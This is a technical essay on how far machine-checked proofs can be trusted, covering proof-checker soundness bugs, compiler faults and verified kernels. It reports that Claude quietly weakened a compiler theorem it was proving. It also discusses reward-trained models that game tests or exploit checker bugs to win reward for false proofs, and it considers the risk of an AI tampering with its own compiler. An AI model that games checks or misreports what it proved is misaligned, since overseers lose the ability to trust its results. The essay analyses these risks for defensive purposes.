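Even running every proof would not check the translation between languages. Cryspen writes ML-KEM in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into F* for the proof. A follow-up paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), identifies three classes of difference between the Rust source and the F* version. If the translation changes what the code does, even a correct proof against a correct specification applies to a different program from the one people run.

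## Programs that check proofs and their own bugs

People can trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the rules, whether the error is careless or deliberate.

However, the checker can have a *soundness bug*, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. If it accepts proofs of both A and "not A", it will also accept a proof of any statement S, such as "this program never writes outside its memory". This is because "A or S" follows from A, and S follows from "A or S" and "not A".

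### How a small program checks a long proof

An AI working in Lean can use tactics of any size, however unreliable, because the checker reads only the finished proof, which the tactics write out in a very simple language. The checker has to handle just a few kinds of step. For example, if p proves "A implies B" and q proves A, then p and q together prove B. The checker confirms that p and q are valid and that A is the same statement in both.

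A proof step can also be a computation. Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the checker applies these rules until both sides are the same. Longer proofs use the same kinds of step, so they do not need a larger checker.

The core of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has only about 400 lines of code. Lean's official checker has several thousand, because its logic has more features. In particular, users can define new data types, and the checker must check that each definition is legitimate and generate the rules for reasoning about it. This is especially complicated for *nested* types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. An expert can read a few thousand lines closely, unlike millions of lines of proof, but that much code can still contain bugs.

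### False theorems without a bug in the checker

A Lean file can run its own code while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use this to add notation, but a malicious file could change what the word "theorem" means or tamper with the Lean installation. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug? A wager*, a LessWrong post by two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, describes several such tricks. A tick in the editor is therefore weak evidence that a proof from an untrusted source is correct.

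The usual defence is a tool called Comparator. Someone writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file, and Comparator processes the untrusted proof in an isolated environment. It exports the proof as plain data that cannot run code, compares the statement it proves with the trusted one, and has the proof checked.

People also need to check which axioms a theorem depends on. Lean's documentation recommends a command that lists them all, and only three standard ones should appear. Any other entry means the proof is unfinished, someone added an assumption, or the proof used *native evaluation*, a shortcut for long computations. Lean compiles the computation, runs it as machine code and adds the result as an axiom, which makes the compiler part of the trusted base.

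Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this shortcut can go wrong. One of Lean's functions cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Together, the two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines in Anthropic's genuine Lean proof.

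The firm found this bug while trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault within about three hours of the report and the remaining mismatch within five days. The bug was not in the proof checker, and anyone who listed the axioms would have seen an extra one for the compiled computation. A separate memory bug in Lean's runtime library was also outside the checker.

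### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean's designers wanted a simpler checker partly because of regular reports of soundness bugs in Rocq, where many features interact. This seemed to work for years, as nobody reported a soundness bug in the checker of Lean 3, the previous version, in its whole release history.

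AI has made these bugs easier to find. Tristan Stérin and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describe a March 2026 search in which Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official checker and a few in unofficial ones. This is only weak evidence that Lean is safer, because Claude had better tips for Rocq.

Four months later, AI did help to find a soundness bug in the official checker. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on July 22, 2026. An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the checker, where cruder attacks already worked, so unlike the next bug, it did not affect people who used Comparator.

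Other proof assistants have the same problem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about that next bug, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. (Developers of proof assistants often call the checker the "kernel".)

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

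Two unrelated bugs let a false proof pass both Lean's official checker and an old version of another checker, nanoda, according to Lean's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official checker did not examine one part of certain nested type definitions. Nanoda examined that part but failed to check a name in one kind of expression. The false proof put an expression that nanoda accepted in the part that the official checker skipped.

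Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Nanoda's bug was already fixed by then, because Jeremy Chen had reported it separately. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

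Using two checkers was still a good defence, because defeating it took two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. But a published bug in one checker is useful to anyone who finds a bug in the other, so people who rely on both need to update them quickly. Lean's release note gave the same advice and warned that the official checker's bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

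The developers then went through the checker more thoroughly. Lean's next major release, on August 10, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five could let a false proof through Comparator if it used only the official checker. The release also added several checks to guard against mistakes in other parts of the code. A Lean release candidate later in August rejected another group of suspicious type definitions outright.

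The bugs were fixed quickly, which is reassuring, but their number is less so. The checker was small and people had relied on it for years, yet several bugs turned up within a few weeks once AI made the search easier.

### Independent checkers

Differential testing works on proof checkers too. If two checkers for the same logic give different results for the same proof, at least one is probably wrong, and developers can find out which.

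The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests programs that check Lean proofs. In late November 2026, it listed 36 entries, written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, Java, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Each entry gets 97 invalid proofs that it should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept, though it can decline a test. The official checker and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. In total, 27 entries accepted no invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six. Some of the weaker entries declined many tests.

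Some of the tests reproduce old bugs. For one kind of data type, a checker has to work out the rules of reasoning and compare them with the rules in the file. Lean Kernel Arena records that Nanoda once compared the file's rules with themselves, so it accepted any rules. In another test, the official checker accepted a false proof up to version 4.33.0, while independently built checkers rejected it. Lean Kernel Arena attributes the flaw to the way the official checker stored earlier comparisons. Lean Kernel Arena's collection now includes Kumar's trick too.

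A perfect score means that a checker avoids the known mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that the checker avoids new ones. The 36 entries are also not all independent. Some are versions of the same program, and a checker called Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the official checker's handling of the relevant types.

Running several checkers takes little processor time, so there is hardly any reason to rely on just one for a proof that protects important software. The official checker needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Nanoda needs 16 minutes, and the fastest checker needs about one.

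### Verified checkers

A checker is a program with a precise specification, so people can also prove it correct. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is a verified version of HOL Light. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle accepts is true according to the standard meaning of its logic. Their proof covers both the source code and the machine code, but it still relies on HOL4's own checker, the description of the logic and the hardware. According to the LessWrong post, Kumar used the Collatz stunt to help launch a company that uses Candle.

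Lean's logic is more complicated, and a checker for it is harder to verify. Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean, and Carneiro and others are proving in Lean that it follows the logic's rules. The work has already exposed one soundness bug. But nested types, where the Collatz bug appeared, were among the last parts the proof did not cover. A finished proof would have exposed the copied mistake, provided it stated the rules correctly.

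### What Gödel's theorem forbids

Lean4Lean is an example of a system verifying its own checker. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what this can achieve. The theorem applies to any formal system that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system is consistent, meaning its rules never lead to a contradiction, it cannot prove its own consistency.

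For a checker written in Lean, there are two different things to prove:

1. Every proof that the checker accepts follows Lean's rules.
2. Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction.

Gödel's theorem does not prevent Lean from proving the first statement, which is ordinary program verification, but it does prevent Lean from proving the second unless Lean is inconsistent. An inconsistent Lean could prove every statement, so its proofs would be worthless. If Lean can prove that this checker accepts every valid proof, the theorem also prevents Lean from proving that the checker never accepts a contradiction, because the two results together would imply the second statement.

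A stronger system can prove the second statement. Lean's logic is about as strong as standard set theory with extra axioms for very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. Adding another axiom of this kind is enough to prove Lean consistent, but we must then assume that the stronger system is consistent. Candle's correctness proof likewise assumes a set theory stronger than the logic Candle checks. In January 2026, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet formalised the set-theoretic proof that Lean's logic is sound.

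In practice, the first statement matters more. The Collatz bug was a mistake in the checker's code, not in Lean's rules. Gödel's theorem does not rule out a proof that the code has no such mistakes.

The same distinction helps when an AI replaces its checker with a faster one. The AI can try to prove that the new checker accepts only theorems that the old one would also accept, which Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out. If it succeeds and the old checker is sound, the change adds no new risk. But an old checker with a soundness bug could accept a false proof about its replacement, so it makes sense to run that proof through other checkers as well.

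### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. This has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

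Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that no human can check a proof of this length. Yet Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof after a day.

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* went through them for the Riemann proof:

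1. *Is the statement right?* Alpöge used a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib and that he had not written.
2. *Does the proof compile?* Dozens of people compiled it. An isolated rebuild at MIT produced a file identical to theirs, byte for byte.
3. *Does it prove exactly that statement?* Comparator confirmed that it does.
4. *Does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers accepted the proof, and it uses only the three standard axioms. Nanoda took 28 minutes, running 80 threads in parallel.

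Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, also ran the official checker on all 175,187 modules of the library, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that the official checker's separate run on the complete exported proof was still in progress on November 22, but nanoda and another independent checker, con-leche, had already accepted that export.

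Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, are verified. According to Mint's summary of the communities' statement, both have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Because of Gödel's theorem, these guarantees must either rest on an assumption beyond the logic they cover or cover only part of Lean's logic. They still address the kind of coding mistake behind the Collatz case.

Sutherland put the chance of a hidden problem at approximately zero. That seems right, because an error would have to get past several separately written programs, including verified ones, only months after people had searched them for bugs.

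### A bet on the next false proof

Most proofs get much less attention. In their LessWrong post, Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine it must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Kumar's disproof would not have counted, because everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was cheating.

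Max is betting that it will happen. AI companies have good reason to train models on Lean proofs, because the checker supplies a clear reward. But reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat, as with the coding agents that learned to game their tests, and a model that finds a soundness bug could receive the full reward for a false proof. This weakens the argument that a small checker is unlikely to have a bug that matters, because rewarding accepted proofs over millions of attempts could steer a model towards a rare bug that an honest prover might never hit by accident.

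Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would probably notice in time. Exploits tend to be brittle, and Lean programmers can inspect an exported proof in many ways without running its code. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz case as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the checker.

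Thomas concedes that this analysis barely covers wrong statements. Many experts have made mistakes in specifications, so a wrong statement may be Max's best chance of winning.

Thomas's argument is convincing for famous theorems, which experts are eager to pick apart, but less so for software. Hardly anyone will spend 48 hours examining 100,000 lines of AI-written proof about a garbage collector, let alone a proof for each of a million small changes. Those proofs need automatic checks that compare the statement, list the axioms and run several up-to-date checkers every time.

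## Compilers and runtime libraries

People write and prove source code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. In a *miscompilation*, the compiler turns correct source code into machine code that behaves differently. Reading or proving the source code cannot reveal this fault because the source is correct, but a test can if its input causes the faulty instructions to run.

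*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a C function that sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns whether x is greater than y. Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 came with a modified version of GCC, a standard C compiler, which turned this function into machine code that returns "true".

Miscompilations often come from optimisation, in which the compiler replaces code with faster code that should do the same thing. Many replacements are safe only under certain conditions, and the compiler may check those conditions incorrectly. In 2025 a compiler bug interfered with how Anthropic's servers picked the next word of Claude's answers.

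A compiled program can also behave unexpectedly even when the compiler is correct. The C standard lists 191 kinds of *undefined behaviour*, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which the program may do anything. Compilers assume that a correct program never overflows a signed integer x, so they replace the test "x + 1 > x" with "true". Yang and colleagues mention a routine edit to Google's Native Client, which runs untrusted code in isolation. The edit introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler then removed a safety check. In such cases the source code is at fault, so a proof about C code has to show that the program never does anything undefined. Such a proof would also fail for the faulty midpoint formula in binary search.

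### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and used it for three years of differential testing. Each program avoids undefined behaviour, has only one correct result and ends by printing a checksum of its variables. If versions of a program built with different compilers print different checksums, testers suspect a bug in the compiler whose result is in the minority.

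Csmith exposed more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler in the study, including those used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Switching off optimisation is only a partial remedy, because eleven of the miscompilation bugs in GCC and LLVM, another open-source compiler, appeared even without it.

On a million random programs, the newest GCC in the study produced wrong code about once in 18,500 tests, and the newest LLVM about once in 500,000. Developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith had found. Ordinary code probably triggers fewer errors, because Csmith is designed to combine features in unusual ways. But Yang and colleagues warn that people who generate code automatically can run into compiler bugs quite often. Some AI-written code may be unusual in the same way as Csmith's programs.

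They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. This is encouraging for anyone who uses one compiler to check another.

### Three remedies

There are three ways to replace trust in a compiler with proof:

- *Prove the compiler.* People prove once that the output matches the input for every program. This takes the most work at the start, but users then get the guarantee for free.
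- *Check each compilation.* In *translation validation*, the compiler stays unproved. After each run, another tool tries to prove that this particular output matches this particular source code.
- *Prove the binary.* Someone proves directly that the machine code meets the specification, so it no longer matters how the compiler works.

*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) outlines how the developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, use translation validation. A decompiler turns the machine code into mathematical functions and proves that they describe what the instructions do. SMT solvers then show that these functions do only what the C code allows. *Michael John Caldwell Gordon* (2018), a memoir of a pioneer of proof assistants, traces the decompiler to work by Magnus Myreen, who wrote a Hoare-style rule for each machine instruction.

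Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, prefers validating the compiler's output to using a compiler that has been proved correct. The best-known proved compiler, CompCert, relies on a different logic from seL4's proofs and might interpret C differently. Any mismatch could leave a gap that neither proof covers. The disadvantage of validation is that it has to succeed again for every build.

Proofs about machine code are harder because the compiler has discarded most of the program's structure. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes a programmer's attempt to have AI models prove that optimised assembly code (machine instructions in text form) matches functions written in Lean. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor the models could get any further. One ready-made example, which counts the 1 bits in a number, needed more memory than the programmer's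 computer had. This was a brief personal experiment, so it doesn't show where the limit is. In the same project, several models could prove four general properties of a table-building function in Lean in about 20 minutes, so proofs about source code are easier for now.

### CompCert's theorem and trusted base

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq. The original version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Its main theorem is:

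*If CompCert compiles a program successfully, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source code.*

A program's observable behaviour is what it exchanges with the outside world, such as its calls to system libraries. Where the C standard permits several results, the assembly code may produce any of them. CompCert may refuse to compile a program, and the theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour.

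CompCert works in many passes, and the usual way to prove a pass correct is by *simulation*. For every step the original program takes, the transformed program must take one or more steps that lead to the matching state. If this holds for every pass, it holds for the whole chain. Some difficult choices, such as which values to keep in the processor's registers, come from unproved code. CompCert can check those choices afterwards, which amounts to translation validation inside a proved compiler.

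*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines all the assumptions behind the compiler's correctness theorem. The table also includes bugs that Csmith found.

| Part | What people have to trust | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | That the unproved steps read the C program correctly and that CompCert's definition of C matches the standard | Six miscompilations of mixed signed and unsigned values; later, an array with 3 bytes instead of 4 |
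| Extraction | Rocq's translation of CompCert into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | None known to cause a miscompilation |
| Assembly output | The code that expands some operations and prints the instructions | Swapped operands in a rare instruction; a wrong memory copy on four processor families |
| Processor model | That each instruction does what the model describes | A missing limit on the size of an offset; registers wrongly listed as unchanged |
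| Other tools | The assembler and linker, which turn the output into a runnable file, and the C library | Not part of CompCert |

The front-end bugs were simple. For instance, CompCert 1.6 compiled "−1 <= (1 && x)" to return 0, although −1 is smaller than either possible value on the right. The main developer then extended the proof to cover the conversions involved. After that, Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time without finding a miscompilation. They found miscompilations in every other compiler they tested. This evidence is strong but limited to programs that Csmith could generate, which at the time did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

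Monniaux and Boulmé found no faults in the proved parts either. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which contains some of CompCert's least sophisticated code, including a long list with a print command for each instruction. In a variant of CompCert, that list printed "nand" as "and", and the developers noticed only when they compiled random programs. Systematic tests of each instruction would catch mistakes like this. Researchers often try to do without extraction instead, although extraction has caused no miscompilations. Monniaux and Boulmé would rather people checked CompCert's description of assembly code against real processors.

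The model wrongly listed some registers as unchanged by certain operations that overwrote them. This did no harm, because CompCert kept nothing important there. But if a developer had added an optimisation that stored a value in one of those registers, and proved it correct, the compiler would have produced wrong code. Anyone who lets an AI keep improving a compiler faces the same risk, because a false assumption in the trusted base can stay harmless for years until a correctly proved change relies on it.

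### CakeML's compiler

People run CompCert as a program compiled by an ordinary OCaml compiler. The developers of CakeML, a version of the programming language ML, avoided depending on such a compiler. They defined their own compiler as a function in the logic of the HOL4 proof assistant and proved it correct there. *Computational Logic* (2017) explains that they then used HOL4 itself to compile the compiler to binary code. This produced a working compiler with a proof that covers its own machine code.

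CakeML also writes machine code directly, so it does not need a separate assembler. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), CakeML supports six processor families, each with a detailed instruction set model. These models are still part of the trusted base. On MIPS-64, one of the six, CakeML had a problem with oversized offsets much like CompCert's. The CakeML team has also extended its proofs down to a processor design.

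Other languages can reuse the lower stages of the CakeML compiler and their proofs, as Pancake does for low-level software such as device drivers. A verified compiler for Dafny is also built on CakeML, so an agent can prove a Dafny program correct and then compile it to machine code with that compiler.

HOL4 is still in the trusted base, and it is an ML program. *Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that CakeML could not compile HOL4 because HOL4 uses ML features that CakeML lacked. Compiling HOL4 with CakeML would not remove the need for trust because, as *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out, a proof assistant with a soundness bug could accept a false proof that it has no such bug.

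### Claude's proof for CertiCoq

Proving a compiler correct used to take experts months or years. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, proved one pass of CertiCoq correct in about 96 hours in February 2026. CertiCoq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language. The pass names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes y = g(x) followed by f(y).

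Human experts had already proved a related pass correct over several months, and Claude used their proof as a template. Claude's proof is longer than the template (7,783 lines compared with 5,294), partly because it is wordier. Paraskevopoulou had started the same proof by hand and given up after about 1,200 lines. Claude first tried to finish that attempt, but got stuck and started from scratch.

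Paraskevopoulou chose which part Claude should work on next, explained some of the reasoning in plain language and reviewed the results. Claude often worked for hours unattended. Its first version of the main theorem was too narrow to use inside larger programs, and Claude corrected it after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out. The paper's summary states that no human wrote any of the proof, but Paraskevopoulou fixed two commands by hand near the end of one file. Nobody recorded how long the human work took, so the 96 hours cannot be compared directly with the months for the older proof.

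Claude also weakened a theorem without saying so. A compiler should turn a program that runs forever into one that also runs forever. The older proof established this by showing that if the source program has not finished after some number of steps, the compiled program has not finished after at least as many. But naming intermediate results can make the compiled program take fewer steps than the source program, in one example two instead of three. Claude removed the bound from the statement and filled the gap with a zero. The change was discovered only during work on the final theorem. Claude also produced a counterexample that shows why the old method fails here.

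The published proof therefore covers only programs that finish. By April, Paraskevopoulou had used AI models to extend it to programs that run forever and to a richer source language, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). GPT-5.4 worked considerably better than Claude for this.

Agents can also build small compilers together with their proofs. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes ten agents that designed a small language in one weekend and proved five optimisations for it. Claude wrote CCC, a much larger compiler for the full C language, in two weeks for under $20,000. Nobody had proved its 100,000 lines correct when de Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* appeared in February 2026.

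### The lean-zip library

A compiled program also needs a *runtime library*, ready-made code for tasks such as reserving memory and reading files. A fault in this library can affect a program that has been proved correct, as a case from early 2026 shows.

Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude convert zlib, the compression library, into Lean. The result is called lean-zip, and it took about 660 Claude Code sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved theorems about this version and began work on a faster one, which it was to prove equivalent. The main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

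decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

According to Lean slides from June 2026, the size limit came from how Claude built the proof, and a later version replaced it with an output limit that the user sets.

This theorem, like the same rule for *encode*, does not require any compression, so zlib's tests are still needed to show that lean-zip uses the right format. The theorem also does not cover files that lean-zip did not create, including malicious ones. When lean-zip reads such files, much of the protection comes from Lean itself, which requires a proof or a run-time check that each array position the program accesses exists.

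Kiran Gopinathan tested this protection and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems, documentation and links to the original C library so that the Claude agent testing the code would not learn it was verified and give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers to attack six parts of the library, added memory-error detectors and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on old zlib bugs. The fuzzers ran the code about 106 million times in about 19 hours.

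Fuzzing found no memory faults in lean-zip's own Lean code. By the 3/n rule, this would bound the failure rate at about 3 × 10^-8 if the runs were independent, but fuzzing runs usually are not. The runs did produce four crashing inputs, which exposed two bugs.

One bug was in Lean's runtime library. To store n bytes, the library reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for information about the block. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the library reserved 23 bytes and tried to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. This is the same kind of overflow as in binary search, but in C++ code that is assumed to be correct in every Lean proof. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. Every version of Lean 4 had the bug until Lean (2026) released a fix on April 14, which makes the program report that it is out of memory instead.

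The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and Claude had proved nothing about that part. An archive records the size of each file inside it. Lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size, so a tiny archive with a listed file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The usual *unzip* program checks the size first.

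Both bugs began with the same unchecked number. If Claude had specified and proved the archive code, lean-zip would probably have rejected the malicious file before the number reached the runtime library. Other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug if they let an outsider choose how much data to read. Neither bug contradicts the theorem, but a user who had heard only that lean-zip was "verified" would hardly expect a small ZIP file to crash it.

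Until version 4.33.1, Lean's runtime library also had a fault in its string-slicing function, which Trail of Bits used for its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even a program written in good faith and correctly proved could, once compiled, behave differently from what was proved when it sliced strings at extreme positions. One way to reduce this risk is to bypass Lean's compiler. Amazon does this with SampCert, a privacy library proved in Lean, which a purpose-built tool translates into the code that Amazon runs. People then have to trust that tool but not Lean's compiler.

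### A compiler fault that copies itself

An AI that builds its own tools will usually compile each new compiler with the previous one. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who co-created the operating system Unix, described how a fault could survive this process without appearing in any source code:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognises the system's login program and adds a secret password to it.
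2. Add a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both changes into it.
3. Compile this version, install it and restore the original source code.

Anyone who now compiles the clean source code gets another tampered compiler. Reading the source code will never reveal the problem, and tests are unlikely to, because the compiler handles almost every other program correctly. An accidental fault could persist in the same way, but only if it miscompiled the compiler so that the fault reappeared, which seems unlikely. The main danger is therefore deliberate tampering by an intruder or an earlier version of the AI.

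*Reproducible builds* address part of this. Developers remove sources of variation such as timestamps, so that the same source code and tools always produce the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build the program on different machines and compare the results, which exposes tampering or a chance hardware error on one machine. The comparison does not expose Thompson's fault, because everybody who uses the same tampered compiler gets the same tampered file.

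David A. Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling*, which he published in 2005, brings in a second, independent compiler. Suppose people want to check an installed compiler B against its source code S:

1. They compile S with the independent compiler, T. The result, B1, differs from B byte for byte because T generates different machine code, but both should behave as S prescribes.
2. They compile S again, this time with B1. The result is B2.
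3. They compare B2 with B. If B is honest and was made by compiling S with itself, the two files should be identical.

A match shows that B corresponds to its source code, unless T contains a fault that leads to the same tampered result. T can be slow and have other bugs, as long as it compiles S correctly. A mismatch needs investigation but may have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the output. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler and later on GCC.

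Diverse double-compiling does not find ordinary errors in S, such as an optimisation bug, because they will appear in both B and B2. Finding those errors takes tests or a proof like CakeML's. Diverse double-compiling adds only two compilations, so an AI could easily repeat it for every new version of its compiler. Keeping T independent is harder. If the same AI wrote both compilers, it could have put the same trick into each, so a safer choice for T is a compiler that other people wrote and that the AI has never been able to change.

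## Operating systems

A correctly compiled program still depends on the operating system to give it memory, run it and store its files. The system's core, the *kernel*, has full control over the hardware. A fault in the kernel can break any program on the machine, even one proved correct.

### What a kernel has to get right

- *Memory isolation.* Each program has its own memory addresses, and a *page table* lists the physical memory behind them. The kernel writes the page tables, and the processor looks up every address in them. A single wrong entry can let one program overwrite another, or the kernel itself. The processor also keeps copies of recent entries, which the kernel has to clear when an entry changes.
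- *Interrupts.* A timer or a device can interrupt the processor between almost any two instructions and make it run other kernel code.
- *Several cores.* Adding 1 to a shared counter usually takes three instructions: load, add and store. If two cores both load 5 before either stores its result, both store 6 and one count is lost. Kernels prevent this with *locks*, which only one core can hold at a time.
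- *Crashes.* The power can fail halfway through a change to several disk blocks, and the files must still be consistent after a restart.

Ordinary Hoare logic assumes that nothing changes between one line of code and the next. In a kernel, another core or an interrupt can change shared data at any moment. Two cores running ten instructions each can interleave them in 184,756 orders, and eight cores can do so in about 2 × 10^66. A proof has to cover every order, including those that don't occur during testing.

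### seL4

The seL4 kernel, first verified in 2009, avoids much of this difficulty by being small. It is a *microkernel*, so it handles only memory, processor time, access rights and communication between programs. File systems, network software and device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system.

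The main proof shows that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. Other proofs show that, under this specification, programs cannot change or read each other's data without permission, or block each other's access to resources. On some processors, translation validation extends these results to the machine code. The first proof took 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the proof itself and the rest on reusable tools. The proofs have since grown from 200,000 lines to over a million, and researchers now use them to test AI provers.

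seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust. This includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches. For page tables, the developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet for memory to behave normally. They proved that it meets them, but people have to trust that the list is complete.

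The seL4 proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel. Disks and network cards often write to memory without going through the processor. Hardware can restrict these writes, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of seL4 accounts for that hardware.

The verified kernel runs on only one core. Its developers are now verifying a design with a separate kernel on each core, which avoids most of the interleaving problem because the kernels don't share data. This design may also be faster, because sharing one kernel behind a single lock can slow critical operations by around 50%, according to the seL4 conference abstracts (2026).

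A usable system also needs drivers and a file system, and seL4's proofs do not cover these. A faulty file system cannot corrupt the kernel, but it can lose the user's files. Automatic verifiers may be able to prove small drivers correct. Heiser mentions a network driver with 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. But such a proof requires an exact description of the device, and manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete.

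### A proof about the bytes of xv6

xv6 is a small Unix-like system for teaching. Its kernel includes much of what seL4 leaves out, such as a file system and drivers for the disk and console. It also runs on several cores and allows interrupts while kernel code is running.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they verified xv6 with Claude Code. They published the first version in September and extended it in October. The kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated a fifth of these, and agents wrote the rest. The project took 102 days, so the two researchers spent less than one person-year on it, though both had already spent years verifying file systems.

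The proof starts from the official instruction set model for RISC-V, written in the Sail language. The model breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as looking up an address in the page table, fetching the instruction, executing it and checking for interrupts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, a disk controller, serial ports, an interrupt controller and power failures. Eight cores and the devices can take their steps in any order, and the power can fail between any two steps.

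*Concurrent separation logic* makes it possible to cover all these orders without listing them. In this logic, code may use a piece of memory only if its proof includes *ownership* of that memory. Take the shared counter again:

1. While nobody holds the lock, ownership of the counter belongs to the lock.
2. A core that takes the lock also gets ownership of the counter. Its proof can treat the load, add and store as if nothing else were running, because no other code can own the counter at the same time.
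3. To release the lock, the core has to give ownership back.

Interrupt handlers and the disk controller follow the same rules. A general theorem then combines the proofs of the individual functions into one about the whole machine:

*Suppose memory contains the bytes of the compiled kernel at every start, and the disk contains the bytes of the original disk image at the first start. Then every execution of the hardware model preserves the kernel's invariants.*

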